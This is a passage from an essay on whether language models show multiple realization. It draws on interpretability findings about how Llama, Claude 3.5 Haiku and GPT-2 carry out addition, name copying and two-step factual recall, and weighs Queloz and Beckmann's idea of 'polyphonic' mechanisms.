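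Misleading maps are less of a worry here than in some earlier experiments, because the researchers trained the maps within each task and then used them to predict the results of swaps between tasks.

The swaps also distinguish two ways of adding months. On a circle with 12 places, 9 and 21 share the place for September. In Llama, however, questions with these two sums produced different numbers when the researchers moved their answers into ordinary addition. A small network trained only to add modulo 12 would have no separate value for 21 if it used a 12-place circle. The two networks would then reach the same month by different steps, and those steps would produce the answer, so the networks would meet conditions (ii) and (iii).

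Condition (i) is the difficulty. Llama answered 82 per cent of the month questions correctly when asked to add no more than 12 months, and most of its mistakes occurred when the answer fell in the following year. A network that adds on a 12-place circle should be as accurate on those questions as on others. An opponent could say, as Polger and Shapiro do of the rewired ferrets, that the two networks have different capacities. The pair is still a good candidate if we consider only how the networks reach correct answers. Nobody appears to have compared such a pair directly.

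Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the units in its feed-forward layer. These units form groups that each compute the sum for one period, and all four tasks use the same units. This is the reverse of multiple realization, because one mechanism serves several abilities. An explanation of how Llama adds numbers therefore also explains how it adds months, except for the conversion back to a month. In 63 per cent of the cases where the model got a month wrong, the swaps showed that it had still computed the correct sum.

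### Several mechanisms in one model

Fodor allowed that one organism might use different structures for the same function at different times. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models do something similar. They call an arrangement "compositionally polyphonic" when several mechanisms have to work together because none is sufficient alone. They call it "realisationally polyphonic" when several mechanisms can each do the whole task, so another can take over if we disable one.

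Their example of mechanisms that work together comes from research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92 and another works out that it ends in 5. Together, these results give 95. Neither pathway can add by itself, so neither meets condition (i) as a realizer of addition. They are two parts of one realizer, like the battery and crystal of a watch.

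This example also weakens the contrast between algorithms and heuristics. Queloz and Beckmann argue that finding a crude rule in a model doesn't show that the model lacks a sound procedure, since the rule may be part of one. An estimate that is off by 3 is a poor answer on its own, but it is enough to identify the sum once another pathway has determined the last digit.

Mechanisms that can replace each other are better candidates for multiple realization. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 for a small circuit that could perform a task with all other connections switched off. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. In twenty searches, they found several circuits that could each perform the task and had little overlap, and no connection was indispensable.

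However, low overlap isn't enough to satisfy condition (ii). When GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", some of its attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. If researchers disable one of them, backup heads in later layers do more of the copying. The backup heads have different weights and a different position, but as far as this description goes, they do the same thing, and duplicates of a mechanism don't count as different realizations. Showing that Chen and colleagues' circuits are different realizations would require showing that the circuits reach the answer through different operations.

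It is also unclear how much the full model relies on each circuit, because a circuit that works with the rest of the model switched off may contribute little when the whole model is running.

A more promising case is how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Queloz and Beckmann describe two routes to the answer. One goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, and the other links Dallas directly to Austin. Looking up a state and then its capital is a different operation from recalling an association between two cities. If each route could produce "Austin" when the other was blocked, one model would have two realizations of the same ability, and they would meet condition (ii) more clearly than two sets of copying heads do. So far, the evidence shows only that both routes contribute to the answer.

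The two routes could still serve different abilities. The direct link helps only with pairs of cities the model has already associated, whereas the two-step route should work for any city whose state the model knows. Both routes have the ability if we describe it as completing this one sentence, but only the two-step route has it if we describe it as finding the capital of a city's state.

When a single model has several mechanisms, an explanation of one may also apply to only some inputs. Queloz and Beckmann warn against concluding that nothing sound is at work on some inputs just because a sound circuit found on others is inactive there. The opposite mistake is to assume that a circuit found on some inputs explains the model's answers to all of them. To extend an explanation from one trained variant to another, researchers therefore have to test it on the same range of inputs in both.
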